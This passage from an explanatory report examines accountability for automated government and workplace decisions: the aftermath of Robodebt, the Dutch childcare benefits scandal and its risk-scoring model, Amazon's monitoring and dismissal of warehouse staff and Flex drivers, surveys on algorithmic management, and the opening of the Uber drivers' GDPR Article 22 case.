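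Other reforms have gone further. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Holmes had recommended that every new proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on the question, and that officials have a statutory duty to assist the Ombudsman. These measures address the two deceptions of 2015 and 2017 more directly than automation. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney, the law professor whose article had helped to expose averaging, argues that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes. He adds that they may help against systemic harm, though this remains untested.

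Australia still had neither the general framework nor the audit body in spring 2026. Chaney called in March for legislation with mandatory transparency, safeguards and oversight, citing concerns about assessments for disability support and aged care. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained in April that nothing had changed on either recommendation. It described newer assessment systems in which a person can still ask the department or a tribunal for a review, but the reviewer can only order another assessment, after which the system makes the decision again.

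## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit applications for its staff to check by hand. In the same period, the authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay sums that many could not afford. The scandal led the government to resign in January 2021. Dutch officials reviewed every application the model selected and made the decision themselves, whereas under Robodebt, software often calculated a debt without any official opening the file. But neither the Dutch officials nor the parents knew why the model had selected an application.

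Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a report about the model, describes it as a small but important part of the scandal. Much of the damage came from the rules for reclaiming benefits, which would have been harsh even without software.

### How a small mistake became a large debt

The Netherlands introduced childcare benefit in 2005 for parents who work or study. The state reimburses high-income families for a third of the cost of registered childcare and low-income families for up to 96 per cent. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and works out the final amount later, so parents who received too much must repay the difference.

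Parents pay the part of the childcare bill that the benefit does not cover. According to Amnesty International, the authority could reclaim the entire benefit if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if the parents paid their share late or incompletely. In an invented example, childcare costs a family €20,000 a year and the state covers 90 per cent, or €18,000. The parents owe the other €2,000 but pay only €1,500. If the authority had recalculated the benefit on the €19,500 that the childcare centre received, the family would have had to repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing approach, it had to repay €18,000. A rich family with the same bill and the same mistake would have had to repay less than €7,000, because it had received a smaller benefit.

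The authority could also label a parent's mistake as intent or gross negligence, and parents with this label could not repay in instalments. Amnesty International reports that the authority applied the label by default, without checking intent, to people it had already marked as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000. The authority used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests more quickly.

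Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, one of the parents, told a parliamentary inquiry that she had been a hard-working mother who always had a smile on her face, until the tax authority sent her a letter demanding €125,000. Michiel van Nispen, the inquiry's chairman, quoted her when he presented its report (*Speech Michiel van Nispen*, 2024). A debt can grow that large if the authority reclaims several years of benefits in full. Her debt was more than forty times the €3,000 threshold, so the default rule would have denied her instalments if the authority had also marked her as a fraudster.

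A parent with such a letter first had to find out what she had done wrong. According to Amnesty International, the authority consistently refused to tell parents which information it considered false or which document was missing. She could object and go to court, but until 2019 the courts upheld the practice of reclaiming everything, so she could lose the whole benefit for paying part of her share late.

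### How the model scored an application

When a parent applied, software calculated the benefit and prepared a draft decision. Once a month it turned these drafts into formal decisions and payments. Before each monthly run, the risk-classification model ranked new applications and changes to existing ones by how likely they were to contain an error. The director of the benefits service, the part of the tax authority that paid the benefit, said the ranking was meant to catch errors early and spare parents large repayments later.

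The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, described the model in a July 2020 report. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The training produced a scorecard that assigned points to several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The model used these points to give every application a risk score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for applications that more closely resembled the incorrect examples. Staff then checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. The benefits service also described the selection rule differently, saying that staff checked every application above 0.8 and some of the highest-scoring ones below it.

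One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The director told the regulator that not having it raised the risk score, but never enough by itself to make the score high. On the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator made a difference of nine points. The model did not distinguish between foreign nationalities, and it counted people with dual nationality as Dutch. Foreigners need lawful residence to receive the benefit, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence.

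The tax authority said it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but the regulator could confirm this only from March 2016 because nobody had documented the model's earlier training. Staff removed the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The regulator found the indicator discriminatory almost two years later.

A government analysis in 2022 found that another indicator besides nationality, based on age and the citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect. The people selected for review were often single, had low incomes and did not have Dutch nationality. The training examples may have contributed to this. If staff had checked some groups more often or more strictly in the past, those groups would have supplied more of the examples of incorrect applications, and the model would have given similar applicants higher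 scores.

According to the regulator's report, staff retrained the model from time to time, and each version had a scorecard that they could read. The regulator obtained eight of these scorecards. The model was opaque to parents and reviewers mainly because the tax authority did not show them the scorecard. Amnesty International calls the model a black box that could change how it worked without a programmer telling it to. That description might suggest a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, in which nobody could have foreseen what a learning machine would do, but the regulator's report gives less reason to think there was one.

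### What the reviewers knew

A reviewer checked the selected application against the legal requirements, and could telephone the parent or write to ask for documents. Sources disagree about what happened to the payments in the meantime. Amnesty International states that the benefits service suspended them as soon as an application was selected. In *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study of its own files, the service says it delayed payments on new applications but continued to pay existing benefits at the old rate. The regulator's account is closer to the service's. But the service admits that in some procedures it stopped the benefit on the day it sent a reminder letter, although the law required it to wait until the deadline in the letter had passed.

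The reviewer could not see which indicators had produced the score. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said that staff received only a citizen service number with each case, not the reason the model had selected it. It argued that they therefore could not distinguish between applicants by other characteristics. The argument has some merit, because a reviewer who does not know that nationality raised a score cannot treat the score as evidence against foreigners. But reviewers also used the benefits system, and the regulator found that they looked at the applicant's nationality there.

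Without the reasons for a score, reviewers also had no quick way to spot a mistake. Suppose a father's application received a high risk score partly because the childcare centre was far from his home. A reviewer who knew this could have asked him about it and learned that the centre was next to his office. Since she knew only that the application was supposed to be risky, she had to go through the whole file, where she might find a late payment unrelated to the score. A reviewer may also trust such a warning too readily, a tendency that researchers have since tested in experiments, some of them prompted by this scandal.

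The reviewer could ask for evidence and clear the application, but she could judge only whether the parent had met the rules, not whether the model had been right to select the parent for review.

### Fraud investigations and the blacklist

The tax authority also used nationality outside the model. A joint team of investigators looked for organised fraud, often by childcare agencies. When it received a tip, it could request the nationalities of the parents involved. Amnesty International reports that after one alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

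In July 2013 the benefits service also requested a monthly list of applicants' nationalities to look for sudden increases. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not establish how long this went on or what staff did with the results. The employee responsible said he had deleted the queries to comply with privacy law.

The investigators sometimes requested the model's risk scores to add to a tip they had already received. A 2023 review by the accounting firm PwC concluded that sharing the scores this way had not directly led the service to cut or stop benefits.

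The authority also kept a separate blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening, of people it suspected of fraud or had found to have committed it. Between November 2013 and February 2020 the list held data on at least 244,273 people, some of it incorrect. According to the tax publisher Nextens, the data included people's nationality and health. Staff consulted the list when they assessed tax returns and benefit applications, so one false suspicion could affect several decisions about the same person.

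### How much harm did the model do?

Some people blame the scandal on harsh laws and politicians' demands for action against fraud, and think the algorithm contributed little. The best evidence for this view comes from the benefits service's 2024 study. The model selected about 26,000 applications for childcare benefit and 67,000 for housing benefit, from just over 80,000 people in total. About 5,500 of these people were later recognised as victims of the childcare scandal. By mid-2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Not all of them had valid claims, but most of the people harmed were probably never selected by the model.

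The study also examined whether reviewers treated parents more harshly after the model had selected them. It compared 600 childcare cases selected by the model with 600 that the service had chosen because the parents received large amounts. In each group, 100 cases had been picked because the parents were recognised victims, so the last row of the table excludes them.

| Childcare cases in the study | Selected by the model | Selected for large benefits |
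|---|---:|---:|
| Staff asked for documents | 448 of 600 | 499 of 600 |
| Staff sent a reminder after no reply or an incomplete one | 71 of 221 | 14 of 197 |
| Staff telephoned the parent or a third party | 96 of 600 | 77 of 600 |
| Staff marked the parent for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| Parent later recognised as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

Almost the same number of parents in the two groups were later recognised as victims, which suggests that reviewers could do as much damage when a simpler method chose the cases. Reviewers sent more reminders to parents selected by the model, but still to only about a third of those who should have received one. The clearest disadvantage for these parents was that they were more likely to be flagged, which sent all their later applications and changes to a reviewer, though this seldom led to new requests for documents.

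The study has some weaknesses. Employees of the benefits service collected the data, although two outside professors checked the method and the results. The employees recorded which steps reviewers had taken, without judging whether the decisions were lawful or the selection justified. The sample contained equal numbers of cases with different outcomes, so its percentages do not describe all the cases the model selected. The study also left out the label of intent or gross negligence. The service gave that label in 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare cases the model selected, about 12 per cent, but had no figure for the comparison group.

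More importantly, the study compares people after selection, but the model mainly affected who was selected. Two families could make the same mistake on their contracts. If one had a low risk score, the software approved its application automatically, and the family might never hear about the mistake. If the other had a high score, a reviewer might find the mistake and reclaim everything. The harsh rules explain the size of the second family's debt, and the model helps to explain why that family was checked. The model gave higher scores to people without Dutch nationality, so they bore more of the risk.

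Reviewers reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of the cases the model selected, but under the rules they applied, a minor omission could be enough for either. The service would have needed to check a random group of applications just as strictly to find out how well the model worked. The parliamentary inquiry's 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), criticised the model for lacking statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias. It also found that the authority had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud.

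Parents could challenge a reviewer's decision. In the childcare sample, 46 of the 67 parents who objected or asked for a revision after the model selected them got at least some of what they wanted. But the roughly 93,000 applications selected across both benefits led to only 3,700 objections and 334 appeals. Objections dealt with the amount of the benefit, and parents could not argue that the model had been wrong to select them, because they had no meaningful information about its existence or how it worked. Reviewers knew of the model but could not dispute a score either, because they did not have the reasons for it.

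### Fines and compensation

In November 2021 the regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister, who was legally responsible for the tax authority's use of personal data, €2.75 million. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) lists three violations: the benefits service had kept records of Dutch citizens' other nationalities without needing them, used nationality in the risk model, and used it to look for organised fraud. The regulator found the last two discriminatory as well as unlawful. The ministry accepted the findings and said it deeply regretted them. *Tijdlijn 5 jaar AVG* (2023), a list of privacy penalties by the law firm Holla, records a further fine of €3.7 million in April 2022 for the blacklist. Nextens pointed out that the government was in effect fining itself.

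The government promised every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud at least €30,000, and more if their losses were greater. By June 2021 it had paid 19,000 parents. Amnesty International criticised the scheme for offering no effective redress for discrimination and warned that some parents would have to wait years. The benefits service wrote in December 2024 that the government still had to decide whether to compensate people for the use of the model itself.

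Money cannot repair all the harm the scandal caused. *Erfenis van onrecht* (Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, 2025) examines the families of victims whose children were taken into care, and describes damaged relationships between the children and their parents.

The newspaper *Trouw* reported on 7 January 2021 that prosecutors had decided against a criminal investigation of the tax authority. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has continued to press for changes in how the tax authority selects people for checks. In its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), it urged the tax authority to plan a test of its automated selection tools against European privacy law, including the article on automated decisions. The regulator's *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026) reports that the tax authority was still under intensified supervision in March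 2026.

### Does a resigning cabinet answer for the decisions?

A parliamentary committee questioned witnesses under oath to find out what ministers and senior officials had known about the campaign against fraud. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Parlementaire ondervraging Kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020). The committee's chairman said that ministers and senior officials had had several opportunities since the benefit's introduction to make other choices and prevent, reduce or repair the harm (Van Dam, 2020, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*). Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, four weeks after the report appeared.

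The resignation meets part of Bovens's definition of accountability. Parliament was entitled to an explanation, its committee questioned the people involved, and the cabinet accepted a political consequence. But according to a summary by Nextens, the committee blamed parliament as well as the ministries, the tax authority and the courts. Lawmakers were therefore judging a failure they had contributed to, and parents who sought an independent judgment from the courts had met the same strict approach there.

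A collective resignation also does little to identify who did what. The record of the Tweede Kamer's 19 January debate on the report shows that Klaas Dijkhoff of Rutte's party asked who had done this and why. Another speaker objected to blaming Rutte alone, because the report had not found that everything was one man's fault and replacing a few people would not solve the problem. That objection fairly describes a failure with many causes, but it is also an example of what Arendt called judging the system, and it leaves open what each minister or official knew and could have changed.

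Responsibility is easier to trace for some decisions than for others. Parliament passed the benefits law, and the tax authority and the courts applied it strictly. The ministry told the regulator that the nationality indicator came from findings in earlier checks, but this explanation does not identify who approved it. The staff who trained the model could see the scorecards, but the reviewers and the parents could not. A reviewer could clear a single application, while the managers of the benefits service could switch off the model. They stopped using it in November 2019 because they needed the reviewers to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints, and abandoned it in July 2020 because it did not comply with privacy law.

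The cabinet took political responsibility for the scandal as a whole, which Arendt distinguished from personal guilt. Its members stayed in office after resigning, because a Dutch cabinet serves as a caretaker until a new one replaces it. When the regulator imposed its first fine ten months later, it addressed the decision to Wopke Hoekstra, who was still finance minister.

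## Amazon's tracking, warning and dismissal of workers

Amazon, the largest online retailer in the United States, tracks its warehouse staff and delivery drivers with software that it also uses in warning and dismissing them. A private company does not owe the public the kind of explanation the Dutch ministers had to give. Much of what outsiders know about Amazon's systems comes from labour disputes in the United States, an investigation by the French data protection regulator, and former employees who talked to journalists.

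Most of this evidence describes the years from 2017 to about 2022, including the accounts of automatic warnings and dismissals in American warehouses and of drivers dismissed by email. Amazon may have changed its practice since. The most recent evidence is a French court ruling from December 2025 on what the company may measure and how long it may keep the results.

### What the scanner records

Employees in Amazon's French warehouses carry a scanner and use it whenever they store, retrieve or pack an item. *Employee monitoring* (2024), the French regulator CNIL's summary of its decision against the company, explains that every scan leaves a record. Software turns these records into indicators of each person's productivity, errors and periods of inactivity.

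Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the decision, notes that the scanners cannot fully monitor "indirect" tasks such as moving bins or training new colleagues. Amazon told the regulator that, for direct tasks, it tracked 43 indicators of quality alone. A supervisor could look up an employee's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions.

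The regulator objected to three indicators in particular. One, which Amazon called the "Stow Machine Gun", reported an error if an employee shelving items scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, on the theory that scanning so fast leads to mistakes. "Idle time" flagged a scanner inactive for ten minutes or more, and "latency" flagged interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

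Amazon's American warehouses had a similar measure called "time off task". Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"* reports that scanners recorded every minute of it, citing internal Amazon documents from a dispute at the Staten Island warehouse in New York. The total included bathroom visits, conversations with colleagues and time lost by going to the wrong place. Managers had to find the person with the most time off task, ask where she had been during each unproductive period and discipline her "when appropriate".

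In a hypothetical example, a woman stores a steady two items a minute, or 120 an hour, until a conveyor jams and leaves her with nothing to store for 12 minutes. She scans 96 items in that hour, so the software records a one-fifth drop in her rate and a period of idle time. Both figures are correct, but neither shows that the conveyor jammed. She can explain this if her supervisor asks, but if the software compares her rate with a target and issues a warning by itself, she has to explain afterwards, and somebody has to be willing to withdraw the warning.

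### Who dismissed the workers in Baltimore?

A worker at Amazon's Baltimore warehouse complained about his dismissal to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that deals with unfair labour practices. In a September 2018 letter responding to the complaint, a lawyer for Amazon said the company had dismissed "hundreds" of people at one warehouse in about a year for missing productivity quotas, according to *How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019), an article on the technology site The Verge. CBS News put the number at about 300 full-time workers, roughly a tenth of the workforce.

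The documents also described how the system tracked each person's rate and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", according to The Minnesota Sun's *Robots Track, Fire Thousands of Amazon Employees Every Year, Report Suggests* (2019).

An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the number to Business Insider and added that terminations had decreased over the previous two years, both in Baltimore and across North America. But the company denied that dismissals were automatic. It said that supervisors could always override the system and that it dismissed nobody without a meeting with a supervisor. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, it also said that its outside lawyer had been wrong to tell the labour board that dismissals were automatic.

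The two accounts are compatible, because software can draft every termination notice without asking a supervisor while the supervisor still has the power to cancel it. A meeting doesn't show that the supervisor made the decision, since he may only be delivering it. To settle the matter, we would need to know how often supervisors cancelled a notice and what happened to them when they did. If they cancelled one in three, they were deciding who lost a job, but if they cancelled only one in a thousand, they were probably rubber-stamping the software's decisions.

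Each account also suited its audience. A worker who suspects that his supervisor dismissed him for an improper reason has a weaker case if the supervisor had no part in the dismissal. Amazon stressed the supervisor's role to the public, which dislikes the idea of dismissal by machine. The lawyer may have made a mistake, as the company said. But a firm can gain from claiming that nobody decided, so investigators have reason to check that claim.

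Another case before the labour board produced figures on discipline in general. The board had filed a complaint over Amazon's dismissal of a worker named Bryson in April 2020, and the company had to disclose records from his warehouse. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) takes the figure in its title from such records. In a separate federal lawsuit, the board accused Amazon of "flagrant unfair labor practices", which the company denied. The notices do not show how much thought managers gave to each one, but a power to override is less useful to a manager who has to process a great many.

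Some workers told Reuters that such conditions had encouraged union campaigns around the country. In March 2022 workers at Bryson's warehouse voted to make it Amazon's first unionised warehouse in the United States. They organised to make the company negotiate with them, whereas Arendt had expected people who could find no one to argue with to become more inclined to violence.

### The French fine and the appeal

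The French regulator, the CNIL, inspected Amazon France Logistique's offices and two of its warehouses in November 2019, after press reports about the company's practices. The CNIL also received complaints from employees. In December 2023 it fined the company €32 million.

The regulator accepted that Amazon's business, with its tight constraints and high performance targets, could justify a scanner system. It objected to the precision and extent of the monitoring. Because the scanners registered every pause, employees might have to justify even the shortest ones. The company also kept all the data and indicators for every employee and temporary worker for 31 days, and used them to plan shifts, assess people each week and decide who needed training. The regulator thought supervisors could do all this with real-time data and weekly totals.

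When Amazon appealed the fine, it called the French regulator's conclusions "factually incorrect", according to Reuters' *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*. It said it measured idle time to find and fix problems in the supply chain, not to control workers' every movement. Even so, SecurityWeek reported that the company would switch off the signal for fast scanning and raise the threshold for idle-time alerts from ten minutes to thirty.

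On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three indicators were lawful and reduced the fine to €15 million. According to ACA-Europe's *Flash 1 2026* (2026), a bulletin from an association of European administrative courts, the court found that the indicators did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not excessively harm employees' privacy or their right to healthy and safe working conditions.

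The court and the regulator described the same indicators differently. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* quotes the court as saying that the fast-scanning indicator was meant to catch errors. In the court's view, it did not pressure workers to keep to a particular speed, and it covered only one of four direct tasks. The court accepted the idle-time indicator because the software ignored shorter pauses. The regulator had treated latency as a record of any interruption of one to ten minutes, but the court understood it to cover only the moments just before and after scheduled breaks. A measure limited to those moments is much less intrusive, so part of the disagreement was about what the software did.

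The court ruled against Amazon on data storage. It found that the company had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days for every one of its purposes, and called this serious negligence. This was accountability in Bovens's sense, but the case was about collecting and keeping data, not what a manager may conclude from a gap in the scans. Other cases, including several against Uber, raised the limits that data protection law sets on dismissal by software.

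The regulator had also found that several people shared one account, with a weak password, for the warehouses' video surveillance software. This made it harder to tell who had looked at the images or done anything else in the software. Amazon did not contest this finding.

### Responsibility in the warehouse

Somebody at Amazon chose the productivity targets, the ten minutes and the 1.25 seconds. These are fixed thresholds, so there is no responsibility gap.

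Supervisors could find out much more than the Dutch reviewers. They could look up individual scans and, because they worked in the same building, ask the employee what had happened. Employees knew less, and the French company could not show that, before April 2020, it had properly informed its temporary workers about the use of their data.

Amazon and its lawyer disagreed about whether supervisors played any part in warnings and dismissals before the software issued them. If supervisors could override the system as freely as Amazon said, they were close to being decision owners, provided they also had time to review each case and were not penalized for overriding it. Privacy International's account of Staten Island partly supports Amazon, since managers there had to question workers before disciplining them, but it also suggests that the software selected which workers they questioned.

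Amazon answered as a company in both the United States and France, and neither country's proceedings were directed at whoever had set the targets. The American labour board dealt with the dismissal of particular workers, while the French regulator and court dealt with the handling of data.

### Stephen Normandin's dismissal by email

Amazon's contract drivers had less contact with their managers than its warehouse staff did. Since 2015 the company has used a service called Flex, in which self-employed people deliver packages in their own cars. Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021) describes one of these drivers, Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old army veteran in Phoenix, Arizona. He had delivered for Flex for almost four years, and his ratings were so good that Amazon asked if he wanted to train other drivers.

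The Flex software rated each driver as Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk. It mostly measured whether the driver reached the delivery station on time, delivered within the expected time and followed customers' requests, such as hiding a parcel behind a planter. A person familiar with the program told Bloomberg that drivers delivered about 95 per cent of packages on time and without problems. The algorithms looked for patterns in the other 5 per cent and decided which drivers got more routes or lost access to the app.

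The rating recorded failed deliveries, but often not the reasons for them. In August 2020 Amazon began sending Normandin to apartment complexes before dawn, when the gates were locked. The app's instructions were to leave packages at the main office, but that was closed too. Neither he nor driver support could reach the customer by phone, and meanwhile he was running late. Around the same time he could not open an Amazon parcel locker. After he had spent half an hour on the phone, support told him to return the packages to the station, and his rating fell sharply. He called again to explain and says support promised to correct the rating, but it took six weeks to recover.

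At three in the morning on 2 October he got up to look for a route and could not log in. An email said his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level" and that Amazon was ending his contract. He had ten days to appeal.

Normandin wrote back that the failures had been beyond his control and that he had reported them at the time. The next day "Pavani G" thanked him for the additional context. He sent more details and received the same message, now signed "Bitan Banerjee", with a promise of an answer within six days. Seven days later "Arnab" apologised for the delay. On 19 October Normandin asked for the specific details behind the decision and copied in Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive. "Taylor F" replied that Bezos had received the email and had asked "Taylor F" to look into it. On 23 October "Raquel" wrote that the review was continuing. On 28 October "SYAM" sent the final answer,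 acknowledging that every driver has difficult days and saying that Amazon had already taken this into account. "SYAM" did not address Normandin's specific claims, and Normandin did not get the work back.

On the same day, Amazon sent a rejection signed with the same name to Neddra Lira, a school-bus driver in Texas who had delivered about 8,000 packages. Her rating had once fallen from Great to At Risk because she found a nail in her tyre and had to give up a route. On 1 October 2020 Amazon told her that her standing was great and that she was one of its best delivery partners. The next day it dismissed her for violating the terms of service. She asked what she had done so that she could respond, but never found out. She fell behind on her mortgage, and a repossession company took her car two days after Christmas with her children's presents still inside.

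Normandin's dismissal and the replies to his appeal carried seven names in all, but he could not tell which belonged to people. Sources familiar with the process told Bloomberg that a machine had most likely written the first few replies in such exchanges, even when they carried a name. Human managers who became involved usually reviewed cases hastily, if at all, because they had their own performance targets. A former support-centre employee said that dozens of seasonal workers with little training handled the problems of millions of drivers.

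### How far the drivers' accounts can be trusted

Amazon called the drivers' complaints anecdotal and unrepresentative. It said it had invested heavily in showing drivers their standing and that it investigated every appeal. Bloomberg interviewed 15 drivers, four of whom said Amazon had wrongly dismissed them, and some former managers, whom it did not name. Interviews with 15 drivers cannot show how often the system made mistakes. It would help to know how many drivers Amazon dismissed and how many won their appeals, but the company's statement, as Bloomberg quotes it, includes neither number.

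The former insiders said that the engineers had worked hard to make Flex fair and had tried to allow for traffic and for apartments that drivers could not enter. But according to the insiders, managers knew that the software would make mistakes and attract bad publicity. The managers decided that trusting it was cheaper than paying people to investigate wrongful dismissals, as long as new drivers were easy to find. If this is right, they expected the mistakes and accepted them after considering the alternative.

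The system's designers at first gave drivers too little time to reach the delivery station, because they had not considered that people eager for work would promise to arrive from too far away. They fixed this only after ratings had fallen widely. Such a fault appears in the statistics because it affects thousands of drivers. A broken locker in one apartment building affects only a few, so the designers are likely to hear of it only if support staff pass the complaint on.

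Amazon's managers and engineers therefore chose the rule. Some of the reasons in a single case, however, were spread across different parts of the company. The support staff who spoke to Normandin knew about the locker, while the software that rated him had only a record of the failed delivery. He could see the rating but not what had ended his contract. The staff who handled appeals could presumably have reinstated him, but according to the former employees, they had neither the time nor the training to be decision owners. Amazon's claim that it investigates all appeals does not contradict this, because an investigation can be very short.

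Nobody was accountable to Normandin for the result. Drivers could pay US$200 to take a dispute to arbitration, but few did, because they thought it a waste of time and money. As independent contractors, they had little other recourse. The worker in Baltimore could at least complain to a federal agency, and outsiders learned how Amazon's lawyer had described the system because of that complaint. Both groups worked for Amazon under similar kinds of software, so the difference in what they could demand afterwards came largely from their legal status.

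### How common is algorithmic management?

Amazon is a very large employer and unusually keen to automate, so its methods may not be typical of other firms. The best comparison across countries is a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy states, reported in *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). In 2024, the OECD surveyed 6,047 mid-level managers by telephone at firms with at least 20 employees in the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

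The survey asked about 15 uses of software. Four of them instruct workers, for example by setting schedules or assigning clients. Seven monitor such things as working time, speed, location, fatigue and the tone of calls or emails. The other four evaluate people by setting targets, keeping leaderboards, and rewarding good performance or sanctioning poor performance. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a brief on the results, gives these shares of managers whose firms used such tools:

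| | At least one tool | Instruction | Monitoring | Evaluation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 90% | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The shares were similar in the four European countries, at 81 per cent in France, 78 per cent in Germany and Spain and 76 per cent in Italy. European and American firms differed more in how many tools they used. According to the OECD's *AI and work*, 76 per cent of American managers said that their firms had at least ten of the 15 tools, while European firms most often had three to five. Most Japanese firms that used any tools had only one.

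Using software to sanction poor performance, the practice closest to the Baltimore system, was also less common than most. Across all six countries, 14 per cent of managers said their firms did this, compared with 23 per cent whose firms used software to reward good performance. A sanction may be a warning or a lost bonus rather than a dismissal, and a human may still decide on it. The survey therefore shows that many other firms track work as Amazon does, especially in the United States, but it gives no reason to think that most let software dismiss people.

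### What managers think of the software

Sixty per cent of managers said that the software improved the quality of their decisions, because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. This fits poorly with the picture of a manager, such as Ines's area manager, who can only pass on what the system has decided. But the managers were judging their own decisions, and the people they scheduled and scored might have answered differently. American managers commonly thought that the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase.

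Nearly two-thirds of the managers whose firms used such tools nevertheless had at least one concern. The most common, at 28 per cent, was that it was unclear who was accountable for wrong decisions. Twenty-seven per cent said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share thought the software did not adequately protect workers' health. Managers could name several problems, so these percentages overlap.

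The first figure is probably the most direct evidence that the concern about decisions no one is accountable for extends beyond a few notorious cases. It comes from managers, who might be expected to know who is responsible. But it does not measure how many wrong decisions have no one accountable for them. A manager whose firm uses software only to plan shifts could give the same answer as one whose firm uses it to discipline staff, where far more is at stake.

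Almost 90 per cent of managers said their firms had some safeguard, such as guidelines, audits, a complaints channel or consultation with workers. The survey did not test whether these measures worked. More than a quarter of managers found accountability unclear, so some of them must have worked at firms with safeguards.

### Why the surveys disagree

Surveys of European workers produce much lower figures than the OECD's. In *A new world of work*, a report by Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, 17 per cent of workers said that a computer program monitored their performance to a large or some extent. Sixteen per cent said the same about allocating their tasks, and 10 per cent about deciding when they had to work.

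Part of the gap arises because the OECD counted firms while Eurofound counted people. If ten firms each have 200 employees and use scheduling software only for the 20 in the warehouse, all ten firms have adopted algorithmic management, but just 10 per cent of their employees work under it. Workers may also be unaware of software that only their manager sees, in which case a survey of workers would undercount its use.

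The OECD also used a broad definition. It included tools that collect data about workers without processing them, so a firm with an electronic record of working time could count as an adopter even if no software ever assessed anyone. The OECD acknowledges in its brief that this breadth explains the high overall rates. The tools did not have to use artificial intelligence either. A firm that only used a program to fill in a rota counted towards the 90 per cent figure just as much as one that used a program to draft termination notices.

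The European Commission's research centre, the JRC, questioned 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries in 2024 and 2025 for its AIM-WORK survey. The survey measured digital tools, digital monitoring and algorithmic management separately, as the researchers explain in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. JRC's *Data from the AIM-WORK survey* (2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of workers use digital devices. About a third use AI for their work, often a chatbot, but asking a chatbot to draft a letter does not put a worker under its management. Monitoring was common, particularly of working hours and of when people entered or left the workplace. Algorithmic management was less common, though the JRC still considered it significant.

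## Uber and what counts as a human decision

In 2020 four drivers took the ride-hailing company Uber to court in Amsterdam because it had closed their accounts for alleged fraud. They argued that software had dismissed them. European law prohibits software from making most decisions of this importance on its own, so the case depended largely on whether Uber's staff had really taken part. Uber insisted that humans had made the decisions. Its interest was the opposite of Amazon's, whose lawyer had found it useful to tell an American labour board that supervisors had no input into dismissals.

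### Four drivers and two reviewers

Three of the drivers were British and one was Portuguese, according to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020). They sued in the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, with support from the British App Drivers & Couriers Union.

Uber's fraud software, ERAF, checked drivers' behaviour against dozens of rules. By Uber's account, a match only started an investigation. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment, explains that the case then went to the company's operational risk team, and that Uber closed an account only if two members agreed. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

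Each driver then received a message that Uber had closed their account for fraud and that the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case, three of the messages gave no details of what the driver had done. The fourth driver's message described the conduct, and Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account.

The drivers argued that the closures were unlawful and that Uber had given them no chance to give their side or contest the decision. They also wanted to know what data Uber had used and how the software had produced its result.

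### What Article 22 prohibits

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ending a driver's contract has a legal effect, and losing an income is significant whatever the contract says. A program that only suggests a faster route falls outside the article.

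Software may decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

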